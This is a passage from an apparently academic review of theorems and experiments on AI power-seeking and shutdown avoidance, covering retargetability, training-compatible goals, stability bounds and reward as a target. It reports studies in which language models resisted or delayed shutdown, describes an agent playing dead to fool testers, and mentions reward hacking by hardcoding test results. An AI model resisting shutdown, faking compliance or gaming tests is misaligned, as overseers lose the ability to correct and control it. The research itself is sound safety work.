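A stronger version requires n such permutations and adds two conditions. The procedure must be able to receive the permuted parameters. Two different permutations must also never produce the same parameters when applied to parameters in the same orbit that favour A.

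Theorem 3.6 then follows by counting. Each of the n permutations maps the orbit members for which the procedure favours A to members for which it favours B. A permutation never maps two different parameters to the same one, so each resulting group is as large as the original. The n groups don't overlap, so the procedure favours B for at least n times as many members as it favours A. In the three-ending game, swapping the ghost with the cherry and swapping the ghost with the apple are two such permutations, which gives the count of four against two.

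The original proof had to show that a swap reverses the preference, which required relabellings that exchange states in pairs. Here the reversal is part of the definition, so any permutation works. The theorem doesn't assume optimality, discounting or a finite environment, although Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to partly observed infinite environments. The hard part now is showing that a given procedure is retargetable.

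Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit either favours B or is indifferent. With one ending on the left and a thousand on the right, that fraction is 99.9%, so more swaps do guarantee a larger majority. But the indifferent members can make up most or all of the orbit. They make up all of it, for example, when the player is optimal and its goal gives every ending the same utility.

The theorem also rounds the ratio of fruits to ghosts down to a whole number. With two ghosts and three fruits, only one full copy of the ghost pair fits among the fruits, so n is 1 and the theorem guarantees only that at least half of goals favour a fruit. When the five outcomes all have different utilities, the actual share is three-fifths. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that a fractional version, here with a ratio of 3/2, holds for optimal choice in general.

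Even two-to-one majorities can't be chained. Suppose a procedure has three settings that permutations turn into one another, and it picks the outcomes X, Y and Z with these probabilities:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

X is more likely than Y in two of the three settings, Y is more likely than Z in two, and Z is more likely than X in two.

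### Maximisers, minimisers and choosers in between

Turner and Tadepalli find that some decision rules that depend only on the expected utility of each option are retargetable. Each option is an outcome lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent can bring about. In the three-ending game, each lottery gives one ending with certainty.

Suppose such a rule favours A under a utility function u, and let u′ be the utility function after the swap. Then:

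p(A | u′) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u) ≤ p(B | u′)

This proof follows the same steps as the original, with probabilities of choice in place of values. The swap exchanges the utilities of A and its copy in B, so the rule picks from the copy under u′ as often as it picked from A under u, and vice versa. The swap must again leave the full list of options unchanged.

Proposition A.11 applies this to seven rules. Two are versions of maximising, which differ in how they treat ties. The others are:

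- A minimiser picks the option with the lowest expected utility.
- A Boltzmann chooser picks each option with probability proportional to e^(utility/T), where the temperature T controls how random the choice is.
- A best-of-k chooser draws k options at random, possibly the same one more than once, and takes the best of them.
- A satisficer picks at random among the options that reach a threshold.
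- A quantilizer ranks options by utility and draws from the top share q of a base distribution, which in the proposition must be uniform.

The table applies these rules, and a purely random choice of ending, to the six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0. Each probability column covers two assignments because swapping the values of the cherry and the apple doesn't change the chance of going right. The probabilities for the maximiser, minimiser, Boltzmann chooser and satisficer come from Turner and Tadepalli, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

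| Rule | Right, if ghost has 10 | Right, if ghost has 5 | Right, if ghost has 0 | Assignments favouring right / left / neither | Average utility obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 10 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 9.97 |
| Quantilizer, top half | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 8.33 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 / 0 / 4 | 7.5 |
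| Best of 2 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 7.22 |
| Random ending | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 5 |
| Minimiser | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli state in their caption that two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour the fruit under all four of the rules they tabulate. This is not true of the satisficer, for which only two of the six assignments strictly favour the fruit and the other four are ties. The proposition still holds, because it requires only that at least twice as many assignments favour the fruit as favour the ghost, and none favours the ghost.

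How many of the six assignments favour going right also depends heavily on the satisficer's threshold. At a threshold of 0, every ending is good enough, so the satisficer chooses at random and all six assignments favour going right. Between 5 and 10, it acts as a maximiser. Above 10, no ending is good enough, so the definition gives both sides probability 0 and all six assignments are ties.

Averaged over the six assignments, every rule in the table goes right with probability 2/3. The same must be true of any rule that picks exactly one ending based only on utilities. Such a rule has some probability of picking each of the best, middle and worst endings. The ghost holds each of these ranks in a third of the assignments, so the rule picks it with average probability 1/3. The average depends only on how many endings are on each side.

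The last column shows that the tendency to go right has little to do with competence. The rules obtain anything from the highest possible utility to the lowest, but their average tendency to go right is the same. The minimiser is a weak example of incompetence, because minimising u is the same as maximising −u and takes as much skill as maximising u. The random chooser is a better example because it ignores its goal entirely, yet its vote is the most one-sided in the table. A Boltzmann chooser's vote also becomes more one-sided as its choices get noisier, and above a temperature of about 10.4 all six assignments favour going right.

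The size of the majority is therefore a poor measure of how strongly an agent pursues power. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a related limit of the retargetability theorem, which covers more decision rules than the earlier results but still establishes tendencies only across orbits of goals, not for any fixed agent.

The proposition allows an agent to choose its outcome badly, but it assumes that the agent can carry out its choice. The random chooser, for example, picks an ending at random and then reliably gets there. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A player who picks each move at random goes right with probability 1/2 in the three-ending game, so the tendency disappears.

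### Habits and other exceptions

A player who always goes left is not retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, because changing the utilities never changes the choice. A player who always goes right and the random chooser both meet the definition, because it only restricts procedures that sometimes favour the ghost. The name is therefore misleading, since a procedure can be retargetable even if nobody can redirect it.

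Even a partial habit of going left can reverse which option most utility assignments favour. Suppose a player goes left unless the better fruit is worth over 5 more than the ghost. The player then goes left if the ghost has utility 10 or 5 and right only if it has utility 0, so four of the six assignments favour the ghost. The proposition does not cover this rule because the rule treats the ghost differently from a fruit with the same utility.

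Mixing the rules in the table doesn't create such an exception. An agent that uses a fixed lottery to decide whether to maximise or satisfice still chooses based only on utilities. A designer who wants to avoid the tendency by changing the decision rule has to make the rule depend on what an option is, as well as on its utility.

A quantilizer can do this through its base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. A designer can choose a base distribution that concentrates on options believed to be harmless. Suppose it gives the ghost a probability of 80% and each fruit 10%, and the quantilizer draws from the top half of the distribution. The player then goes left with probability 100% if the ghost is the best ending, 80% if it is in the middle, and 60% if it is the worst, so the player is more likely to choose the ghost than a fruit under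 all six assignments.

No goal can change this, because the probability that a quantilizer picks an option from a given set is at most the set's base probability divided by q. Here the limit for going right is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to any base in which each option in the larger set is at least as likely as every option in the smaller one. The conjecture doesn't cover this example, because the base heavily favors the smaller set.

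They also give a rule that uses no utilities. It takes a number from 1 to 6, picks the ghost if the number is 1 and otherwise picks a fruit. Five of the six numbers lead right, although the game has only two fruits. A rule that picked the ghost for 1 to 5 would lead left for five of the six numbers in the same game. The environment's options therefore determine which direction most parameter values lead to only when the procedure treats those options alike. For any other procedure, one has to know how its parameter affects its choices.

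### Learners that never find the larger set

Reinforcement learning is such a procedure, with the reward function used in training as its parameter and the trained policy's behaviour as its output. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy.

Their simplest case is a learner with five levers, each of which pays a fixed amount, and 100 trials. On most trials the learner pulls the lever with the highest estimated payoff. With a small probability ε it tries one of the other four instead. The learner finds the best lever with probability at least

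1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

Turner and Tadepalli take this to be close to 1, whatever the initial estimates, and conclude that the learner favours levers 2 to 5 over lever 1 by four to one. The bound is 0.92 with ε = 0.1, but only 0.22 with ε = 0.01, where the conclusion can fail.

Suppose the learner starts with a high estimate for lever 1 and estimates for the other four that are lower than any of their actual payoffs. After trying lever 1, it switches only if it happens to explore a better lever. With ε = 0.01, the probability that it still prefers lever 1 at the end is about 0.78 if one other lever is better, 0.61 if two are and 0.47 if three are. The learner is therefore more likely to end up preferring lever 1 than one of the other four whenever lever 1's payoff is among the top three. This is true in 72 of the 120 possible orders, a majority, because a learner that explores too little behaves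 much like one with a fixed habit.

Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as a historical example of the same problem. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published tests of the game. They infer that it never picked up the key in the first room, which a player needs in order to leave.

The goals considered here give reward only for items such as keys and swords. A learner that never picks up an item gets zero reward whatever the items are worth, so training produces the same policy under every one of these goals. Swapping the values of the key and the sword therefore can't make DQN leave the room.

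Go-Explore, an algorithm published in 2021 that solved the game, is better at discovering distant parts of the temple and remembering how to get back to them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect it to be much more retargetable. They infer this from how well the two algorithms explore; they did not train either one on swapped rewards. They also exclude the reward function that values every item at zero. A policy trained on that function would have nothing to learn from, so they expect the policy to stay in the first room, and permuting the zeros would leave the function unchanged.

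"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that learning algorithms generally become more retargetable as they improve. For example, suppose a game rewards the player only for being in the starting position. Almost any algorithm can learn to stay there. If the reward moves to the end of the game, only an algorithm that explores well enough to finish the game can learn to reach it.

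In 2022 they applied the same reasoning to shutdown. They thought trained agents failed to resist being switched off because the agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions required, not because resisting would have earned no extra reward. If that is right, this protection disappears as agents become more capable.

But the ability to follow any goal also helps designers who want a harmless one. A more retargetable algorithm can seek power under a larger majority of reward functions without making designers any more likely to choose the dangerous ones. Turner and Tadepalli list alignment with human interests as a case in which their results are not concerning, and they point out that people might want a map-making robot to protect itself from deactivation.

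### When more options give less power

An agent's knowledge can change which state gives it more power. In the environment Turner and colleagues use to show this, the left-hand state leads easily to two endings. The right-hand state leads easily to only one, but hidden actions there lead to two more.

Their version of POWER for limited agents uses a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy the agent knows. The agent's POWER at a state s is then

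POWER(s, γ) = E[(1 − γ) × V(s′, γ)]

where s′ is the state the agent reaches next under its policy, V is the value of continuing with the same policy, and the average is over goals and chance. At γ = 1 one takes the limit. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is the original POWER.

With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the left-hand state has POWER 2/3 for an agent that knows how to reach both of its endings. The right-hand state has POWER 1/2 if the agent knows neither of the two hidden actions, because it has only one ending to aim for. If the agent learns one hidden action, both states have POWER 2/3. If it learns both, the right-hand state has the higher POWER, 3/4.

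The agent's behaviour changes in the same way. If the rewards of the endings are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, an agent that knows neither hidden action prefers an ending on the left with probability 2/3, while one that knows everything prefers an ending on the right with probability 3/5. Proposition A.11 gives the correct majority for the first agent, the left, if one leaves out the endings it doesn't know how to reach. A forecaster who counts every ending the environment allows will wrongly predict that this agent tends to prefer the right.

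### Stopping before the optimum

Planning algorithms often approach an optimal policy step by step. Value iteration, for example, starts with an estimated value for each state and repeatedly updates it from the estimates for the states that can follow. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a sequence of procedures approaches a procedure with an n-to-one tendency, then under mild conditions every procedure after some finite point in the sequence also has that tendency. If the conjecture holds, long but finite runs of value iteration would tend to produce power-seeking policies, and the effect of random starting estimates would fade.

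They have not proved this, and the mild conditions would have to exclude at least two kinds of case, one of which involves ties. The satisficer with threshold 3 favours going right, towards the fruit, under two assignments and is indifferent under four. A procedure could approach this satisficer while always giving the ghost a tiny advantage in the four tied cases. At every finite step, it would favour the ghost under four assignments and the fruit under two, but in the limit two assignments favour the fruit and none favour the ghost.

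The other case can arise even without ties. Suppose a player maximises utility except that, after t steps of calculation, it overrates the ghost by 1/t. Consider only goals that give the three endings different utilities. The player eventually makes the best choice for each of these goals. But at every step there are some goals whose utilities all lie within 1/t of one another, and for those the player goes left under all six assignments. Every orbit therefore reaches its two-to-one majority eventually, but no single number of steps is enough for every orbit. Value iteration can produce this kind of error if its starting table sets the ghost's value too high, since each update multiplies the overestimate by γ.

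### Whether trained systems pursue reward

The 2021 theorems assume that the agent tries to obtain reward. Turner now considers this assumption mistaken for trained neural networks. In 2022 he argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce systems whose main aim is reward, and that the reward function used in training does not describe the agent's goals.

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, use reward to adjust the network so that the computations that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The network is processing information about trash and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens computations about them.

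The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. Training has given it a tendency to clear up trash, and pressing the button would make it care about the button instead. Its present aims therefore give it a reason not to press the button, whereas a robot that wanted reward would try to press it.

Training selects policies for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and the only red object is there, training favours reaching that place and reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness, but humans don't make fitness their main aim.

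Turner also rejects the use of convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually reach an optimal policy. These theorems usually require the learner to try everything, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. This is a reason not to rely on the finite-computation conjecture for trained systems, since the conjecture's application to power-seeking starts from algorithms that converge to optimal policies.

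These arguments mainly concern policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment. Turner accepts that the idealised agent AIXI would maximise reward, and he suspects that the important factor is how much a system searches while it acts. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Even if gwern is right, the theorems about optimal agents would apply only to the extent that those algorithms come close to an optimal policy.

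Turner has since revised part of the argument. He had assumed that a network would have no concept of reward early in training, so there would be no reward-seeking computations to strengthen. But language models learn about rewards and AI systems from text before reinforcement learning begins. He therefore considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will come to seek reward for its own sake, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this spontaneously.

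He distinguishes it from the common case where a model scores well in an unintended way, for instance by writing the expected test results directly into a program. That behaviour shows that the task rewarded the wrong thing, but not whether the model values the reward itself.

Retargetability avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a policy to pursue reward. It requires only that permuting the reward function used in training moves the trained behaviour from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. But proposition A.11 doesn't establish this for a neural network, because it covers rules that depend only on the utilities of the available options. A network's choices also depend on its starting weights, the situations it encountered in training and what it computed in them. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different reward functions would give a capable agent correspondingly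 different internal goals, but they label this as speculation.

Turner thinks the focus on optimal policies is a distraction for AI alignment, and that the retargetability paper has a better chance of applying to realistic agents than its predecessor. He finds it informative about agents that choose by consequences, such as how many diamonds a decision will produce. But he delayed publicising it, partly because he thought it might reinforce common worries about utility maximisers, which he considered subtly mistaken. To test whether the result applies to a particular training process, one would have to retrain the system with permuted rewards and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

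## Agents deployed in an environment they were not trained in

Training rules out any goal that would have made the agent behave differently in the situations it practised. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the remaining goals, rather than every rearrangement of a goal. They prove that most of these goals still favour avoiding shutdown if the agent faces the choice in a part of the environment it has never visited.

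### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. A reward function is training-compatible if, in every visited state, it makes the trained agent's action the best one.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which every training level has a coin at the far end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both compatible goals, because the same moves achieve both. In a 2022 experiment they cite, researchers put the coin somewhere else, and the agent ignored it and went to the end.

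Suppose the agent is in a state it has never visited. One action certainly shuts it down, and the others lead to more unvisited states. Rewards are never negative. Shutdown gives a reward only once, whereas a terminal state in the original theorems keeps giving one. The agent does whatever is optimal under the compatible goal it has learned.

### Why a swap changes the choice

Let T be the reward for shutdown and C the reward of a recurrent state, such as the cherry, that the agent can reach. The proof needs a measure of how much time the agent could spend there. Take a policy that is certain to reach the state and to keep returning to it, and define its discounted visit count as

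V = P(there at step 1) + γ P(there at step 2) + γ² P(there at step 3) + …

If the agent arrives at step 2 and stays forever, V is γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. For any recurrent state, V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so V exceeds 1 when γ is close enough to 1.

Suppose that V is above 1 and that shutdown is optimal under the learned goal.

1. Shutdown is worth γT, because its reward arrives once, at the next step.
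2. Going to the cherry is worth at least γVC. The agent may also collect other rewards on the way, but none of them is negative.
3. Since shutdown is optimal, T is at least VC. If T is positive, it must then be greater than C, because V is above 1.
4. Now swap the two rewards. Shutdown is worth γC, and going to the cherry is worth at least γVT.
5. VT is greater than T, and T is greater than C, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

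Krakovna and Kramar don't mention the condition that T is positive. If T is 0, shutdown can be optimal only when every state the agent could reach also has a reward of 0. The agent is then indifferent, and the swap changes nothing, so such goals have to be counted as ties.

### The share of goals that avoid shutdown

Suppose n reachable recurrent states have a visit count above 1. Krakovna and Kramar argue that swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any of these states always produces another compatible goal, because the swap affects only states the agent never visited.

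Under a goal that favours shutdown, T is larger than the rewards of all n states. After a swap, the largest of these n + 1 rewards belongs to whichever recurrent state took part, so swaps with different states produce different goals. The retargetability theorem, applied to compatible goals only, then gives the count: if m goals in an orbit favour shutdown, at least n × m favour avoiding it. Leaving ties aside, the share that avoids shutdown is at least

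nm/(nm + m) = n/(n + 1)

In the three-ending game, with the ghost as shutdown, n is 2 and the guaranteed share is 2/3. For goals that value only one ending, the share is exactly 2/3. With utilities 10, 5 and 0 and γ = 0.9, however, going right is best in all six assignments, because a fruit worth 5 with a visit count of 9 contributes 45, which is more than a single reward of 10.

### How patient the agent must be

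A state that the agent first reaches at step k and never leaves has a visit count of γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ), and it counts towards n if this exceeds 1. For k = 10, that requires γ⁹ to be greater than 1 − γ, which is true when γ is above about 0.82. At γ = 0.8, γ⁹ is 0.13 and 1 − γ is 0.20, while at γ = 0.85 they are 0.23 and 0.15.

| How the agent can use the state | γ must exceed about |
|---|---|
| Reach it at step 2 and stay | 0.50 |
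| Reach it at step 10 and stay | 0.82 |
| Reach it at step 10 and be there every second step | 0.86 |
| Reach it at step 100 and stay | 0.97 |

As γ rises, more distant states count, and the theorem guarantees that the agent avoids shutdown for a larger share of goals. In a long corridor where the agent can stop for good at any step, only the first stopping place counts at γ = 0.5, and the guaranteed share is half. At γ = 0.9 the first 22 count and the share is 96%, and at γ = 0.99 the first 459 count and the share is 99.8%. States this distant count because shutdown gives reward only once. If it kept giving reward, the proof would fail for every state that the agent reaches later than shutdown.

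### Six simplifying assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list the following assumptions and invite others to relax them:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

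Clark notes that the result is analytic, not experimental. Whether it applies to a real agent depends mostly on the assumptions that the goal is chosen at random and that the agent has no route back to familiar states.

### Does training pick a goal at random?

Without the random choice, n/(n + 1) is only a share of goals, not a probability. Assuming a random choice is a strong assumption because the definition of compatibility does not limit the rewards of unvisited states.

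Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies his objection to counting options to the random draw of reward functions as well. Someone who has learned that stealing is wrong will probably not steal the first unattended albino snake they see, however many other things they could do with it. Agents likewise learn to recognise features such as snakes and theft, and new situations share these features with old ones. He also notes that "equally likely" has no clear meaning when there are infinitely many reward functions, and suggests limiting the draw to a finite set.

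CoinRun supports this objection. If a level with the coin in a new place contains only unvisited states, the compatible goals include rewards for standing at any spot in it. These goals far outnumber those about the coin or the end of the level. An agent with a randomly chosen goal would therefore head for some arbitrary spot, but the real agent went to the end of the level.

Brown and Young (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and retrained most of them on a second object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training.

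Agents tended to go for objects that shared features with their training goals, and shape usually mattered more than colour. When agents were trained in two stages, features they had learned to value in the first stage kept some of their value after the second. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Using one set of 57 parameters for all 298 agents, it predicted preferences better than the simpler models they compared it with. It could also predict the effects of two-stage training when fitted only to agents trained in one stage. These results show that the agents' goals in new mazes were not random.

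The experiment supports the assumption that agents learn a goal. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. But they used only one type of network, with one training run per sequence of goals, and the agents had no option to shut down.

The training rewards also show how easily the assumption about negative rewards can fail. The agent received a reward of −0.1 for each step before it reached its goal, which is a common way to encourage speed. An agent that learned to value states this way could have a reason to end the episode early.

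Thorstad's objection removes the case for a uniform draw, but a trained agent may still resist shutdown because it may generalise wrongly from training to a new situation. If training always rewarded finishing the task, the most natural generalisation might be to finish the task before shutting down.

A weaker version of the assumption may be enough. The earlier bound of n/(n + k) still applies if training makes each goal that favours shutdown at most k times as likely as any of its n partners. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the bound falls below 1/2 only when k is above 22. Training an agent specifically to accept shutdown could easily make k that large.

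### What a route back to familiar states would change

Training restricts the rewards of visited states, so one can't freely swap those rewards with the shutdown reward. If the agent could return to visited states, they would no longer count towards n.

They could still make shutdown less attractive. Suppose the learned goal gives a reward of 1 per step for staying in a familiar room, no state gives a reward above 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that can get back to the room in two steps gains nine times as much by returning as it could from shutdown. It will avoid shutdown whatever the rewards of the new states are, so in this case the conclusion doesn't depend on those rewards being drawn at random.

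Routes in the opposite direction are a bigger problem for the proof. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that during training the agent stayed in a room worth 1 per step, or 100 in total. A door it never tried leads to a place where it can either shut down or sit on a sofa forever. A goal that gives 10 for shutdown and 0 for the sofa is compatible with this behavior, because leaving the room would bring at most 10.

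After the swap, the sofa is worth 10 per step, or almost 1,000 in total, so the agent should have gone through the door during training. The swapped goal is therefore incompatible with training, and the goal that favours shutdown is no longer paired with a compatible one. Krakovna and Kramar's argument that a swap doesn't change the rewards received in training fails in this case. It works if the agent can't reach the new region from its training states, for example because it only gets there when the designers put it there.

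The shutdown state must also be new to the agent. If the agent experienced it during training, that state's reward can no longer be swapped.

The requirement that all reachable states be new is easy to meet if a state includes every pixel on the screen, since a new CoinRun level may then consist entirely of new states. But many of these states closely resemble old ones, so it is implausible that their rewards would be assigned at random. Random rewards are more plausible if the modeller merges states that the agent treats alike, but then the agent will seldom be in a region where every state is new.

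### When a small change leaves shutdown intact

Designers often test an agent in one setting and deploy it in a similar one, which is the case that Gunter and colleagues study.

Their bisimulation metric measures how differently things can go from two states. For each action, it compares the immediate rewards and the probabilities of the next states. To compare probabilities, imagine each distribution as a pile of earth and find the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other. Moving earth from one state to another costs more the further apart those states are under the same metric. The definition therefore refers to itself, and in this way it takes in everything that can happen later. In a version that Gunter and colleagues use, the distance between two states is the largest value, over all actions, of

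(1 − γ) × difference in reward + γ × cost of reshaping the probabilities

If the agent can never leave either of two states, and their rewards are 0 and 0.05, the distance between them is 0.05. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

In the theorem for near-optimal policies, the limit on the average time to shutdown rises only from N steps to N + 1, while the tolerance for suboptimal policies halves from ε to ε/2. The theorem requires that the original limit hold from every state, and that there be a gap between shutdown and every other state, so that no other state closely resembles it.

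The three-ending game doesn't meet the starting condition, because a player at the cherry can't reach the ghost. Suppose instead that the player can stay at a fruit or step back to the start. The ghost stands for shutdown and gives a reward of 1 per step forever. A fruit gives 0.5 per step, the start and the fork give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

At the cherry, a policy within 1 of optimal must leave with probability at least 0.21 at each step, so the player stays for at most 4.9 steps on average. If the fruits' reward rises to 0.52, that limit rises to 5.1 steps, but under a policy within 0.5 of optimal the player stays for at most 2.7 steps on average. The stricter tolerance makes up for the change in the environment. Halving the tolerance is convenient but not necessary, since for small enough changes both ε and N can stay as close to their original values as one likes.

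However, reaching shutdown eventually is a weak form of safety. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment meet their definition. If that chance were one in a million, the agent would run for about a million steps on average, and it could resist being switched off in the meantime.

### Playing dead

Because of the gap around shutdown, no states resemble shutdown closely enough for an agent to play dead in them. Gunter and colleagues compare playing dead to the behaviour of digital organisms in computer experiments on evolution.

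Suppose true shutdown has a reward of 0 and fake shutdown has a reward of 0.001 per step. At each step of fake shutdown, the agent also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping to a state with a reward of 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the distance between true and fake shutdown is only about 0.01. A tester who watched fake shutdown for 100 steps would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the agent escape.

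True shutdown is worth 0 to the agent, and fake shutdown is worth about 0.1. An optimal agent that could choose either would choose the fake one, even though the gain is small. In the construction Gunter and colleagues use for their proof, the agent doesn't have this choice, because every path that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the fake state, as it would with a faulty off switch.

### A bound for fixed policies

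Deploying a language model doesn't normally mean finding a new optimal policy, since the same network runs on slightly different inputs. Gunter and colleagues model this case separately. Each state includes an embedding (the list of numbers the network uses to represent its input) and facts about the world that the network can't see. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the network can produce.

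They measure a change in the environment by how far the embeddings move and how much the transition probabilities shift. The movement of the embeddings counts for more if the network is sensitive to its input or if there are many states. For small enough changes, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × number of shutdown states

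Here λ describes how slowly the process settles. Among runs that could still end in shutdown, it is roughly the share that remain undecided after one more step. With one shutdown state, the multiplier is 110 at λ = 0.9 and 10,100 at λ = 0.99. For a change of size 0.001, the maximum fall is therefore 0.11 at λ = 0.9 and 10.1 at λ = 0.99. The second bound is useless because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

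This bound still holds if the agent plays dead. The policy stays the same when an exit appears, and replacing true shutdown with a fake one counts as a large change because it redirects whole transition probabilities. But Gunter and colleagues expect the bound to become less useful as models improve. A more capable model can better distinguish testing from deployment, so its embeddings of the two are likely to be further apart.

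### How the results fit together

| | What one knows about the agent | Change in the environment | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and Kramar | It optimises a randomly chosen compatible goal | The agent can reach only unvisited states | It avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), leaving ties aside |
| Gunter and colleagues, near-optimal policies | Its reward function, and that it is close to optimal | Small, with nothing that closely resembles shutdown | It still shuts down, after at most slightly more steps |
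| Gunter and colleagues, fixed policies | Its policy | Small shifts in embeddings and transition probabilities | The probability of shutdown falls by a limited amount |

The results are consistent because they make different assumptions about what the agent values in new states. If an exact copy of the training environment has the same rewards but new names for its states, it is at distance 0 from the original under the bisimulation metric, and an agent that shut down in the original will shut down in the copy. Krakovna and Kramar treat every state in the copy as unvisited, so the learned goal can assign any reward to each of them.

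A designer who doesn't know what goal the agent has learned therefore can't rely on the stability theorem for near-optimal policies. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem of agents learning unintended goals. A designer who knows only how the agent behaved in training is closer to the setting Krakovna and Kramar analyze, although the agent's goal probably isn't drawn at random, as they assume.

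### How language models respond to shutdown requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven language models to respond. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software problems), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations with developers). Six different requests, each tried at ten positions in every recording, gave 63,000 tests across the seven models. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator.

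The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. If their goals in these situations were random, they should have avoided shutdown at least half the time, even with only one alternative to it. The results are therefore further evidence against the assumption that goals are drawn at random. They don't test the theorem as a whole, because developers train language models to follow instructions, and a request to stop is unlikely to be new to the models.

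Qwen 3.8 27B's compliance varied between settings. It failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Within Terminal-Bench, its failure rate fell from 21.6% near the start of the recordings to 2.9% near the end. Four of the other models failed at most 1.1% of tests on each benchmark. Biyani and colleagues didn't measure how far apart the settings are under either of Gunter and colleagues' metrics, so these figures can't confirm or refute the stability theorems.

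Small changes in wording can have large effects too. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 were notified of an imminent shutdown while solving maths problems. They prevented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. For a network whose output depends this much on one instruction, the bound for fixed policies would allow only very small changes.

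Some of the refusals in *ShutdownMod* are consistent with a model carrying over the aim of finishing its task. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. In about a quarter, the model's stated reason was the importance of the task, though that may not be the actual cause.

Other refusals may have been sensible, because without the signature check a model can't tell an operator's request from text planted by an attacker. When Biyani and colleagues removed the check, the failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 planted ones.

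### Training for indifference to the time of shutdown

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to have no preference about when they shut down. Their method reduces an agent's reward each time it repeats a running time. The agent then earns the most reward by mixing short and long runs and working as well as it can in each.

They fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 prompts that offered a choice of shutdown time and quality of work. They then tested whether the models would give up points to make a later shutdown more likely, a kind of choice the training hadn't included. In one prompt, doing so lowered the score by 2 points at either shutdown time but raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, because it made the longer and more productive run more likely.

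The October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* reran the language-model experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly caused the earlier results. In the rerun, Qwen3-14B paid in 87% of its answers after conventional fine-tuning and in 68% after the new training. Across the four models, the new training lowered the rate of paying by 5 to 20 percentage points.

This is also evidence against the random draw, since training on one kind of choice changed another kind in the intended direction. The conventionally trained models tended to avoid early shutdown, but specifically because longer runs earned higher scores. When paying would have lowered the expected score as well, they paid in only 2% to 6% of answers. Even after the new training, the four models paid to delay shutdown in 66% to 93% of answers on the main test. However, the prompts only described a shutdown,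 and no model had to act to prevent a real one.

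## Environments and goals that change over time

In a non-stationary environment, the rules keep changing while the agent acts, whereas the move from training to deployment changes its surroundings once. For instance, a shop may shut at six, or a flood may wash away a bridge. The original theorems assume fixed rules, so they do not cover such cases.

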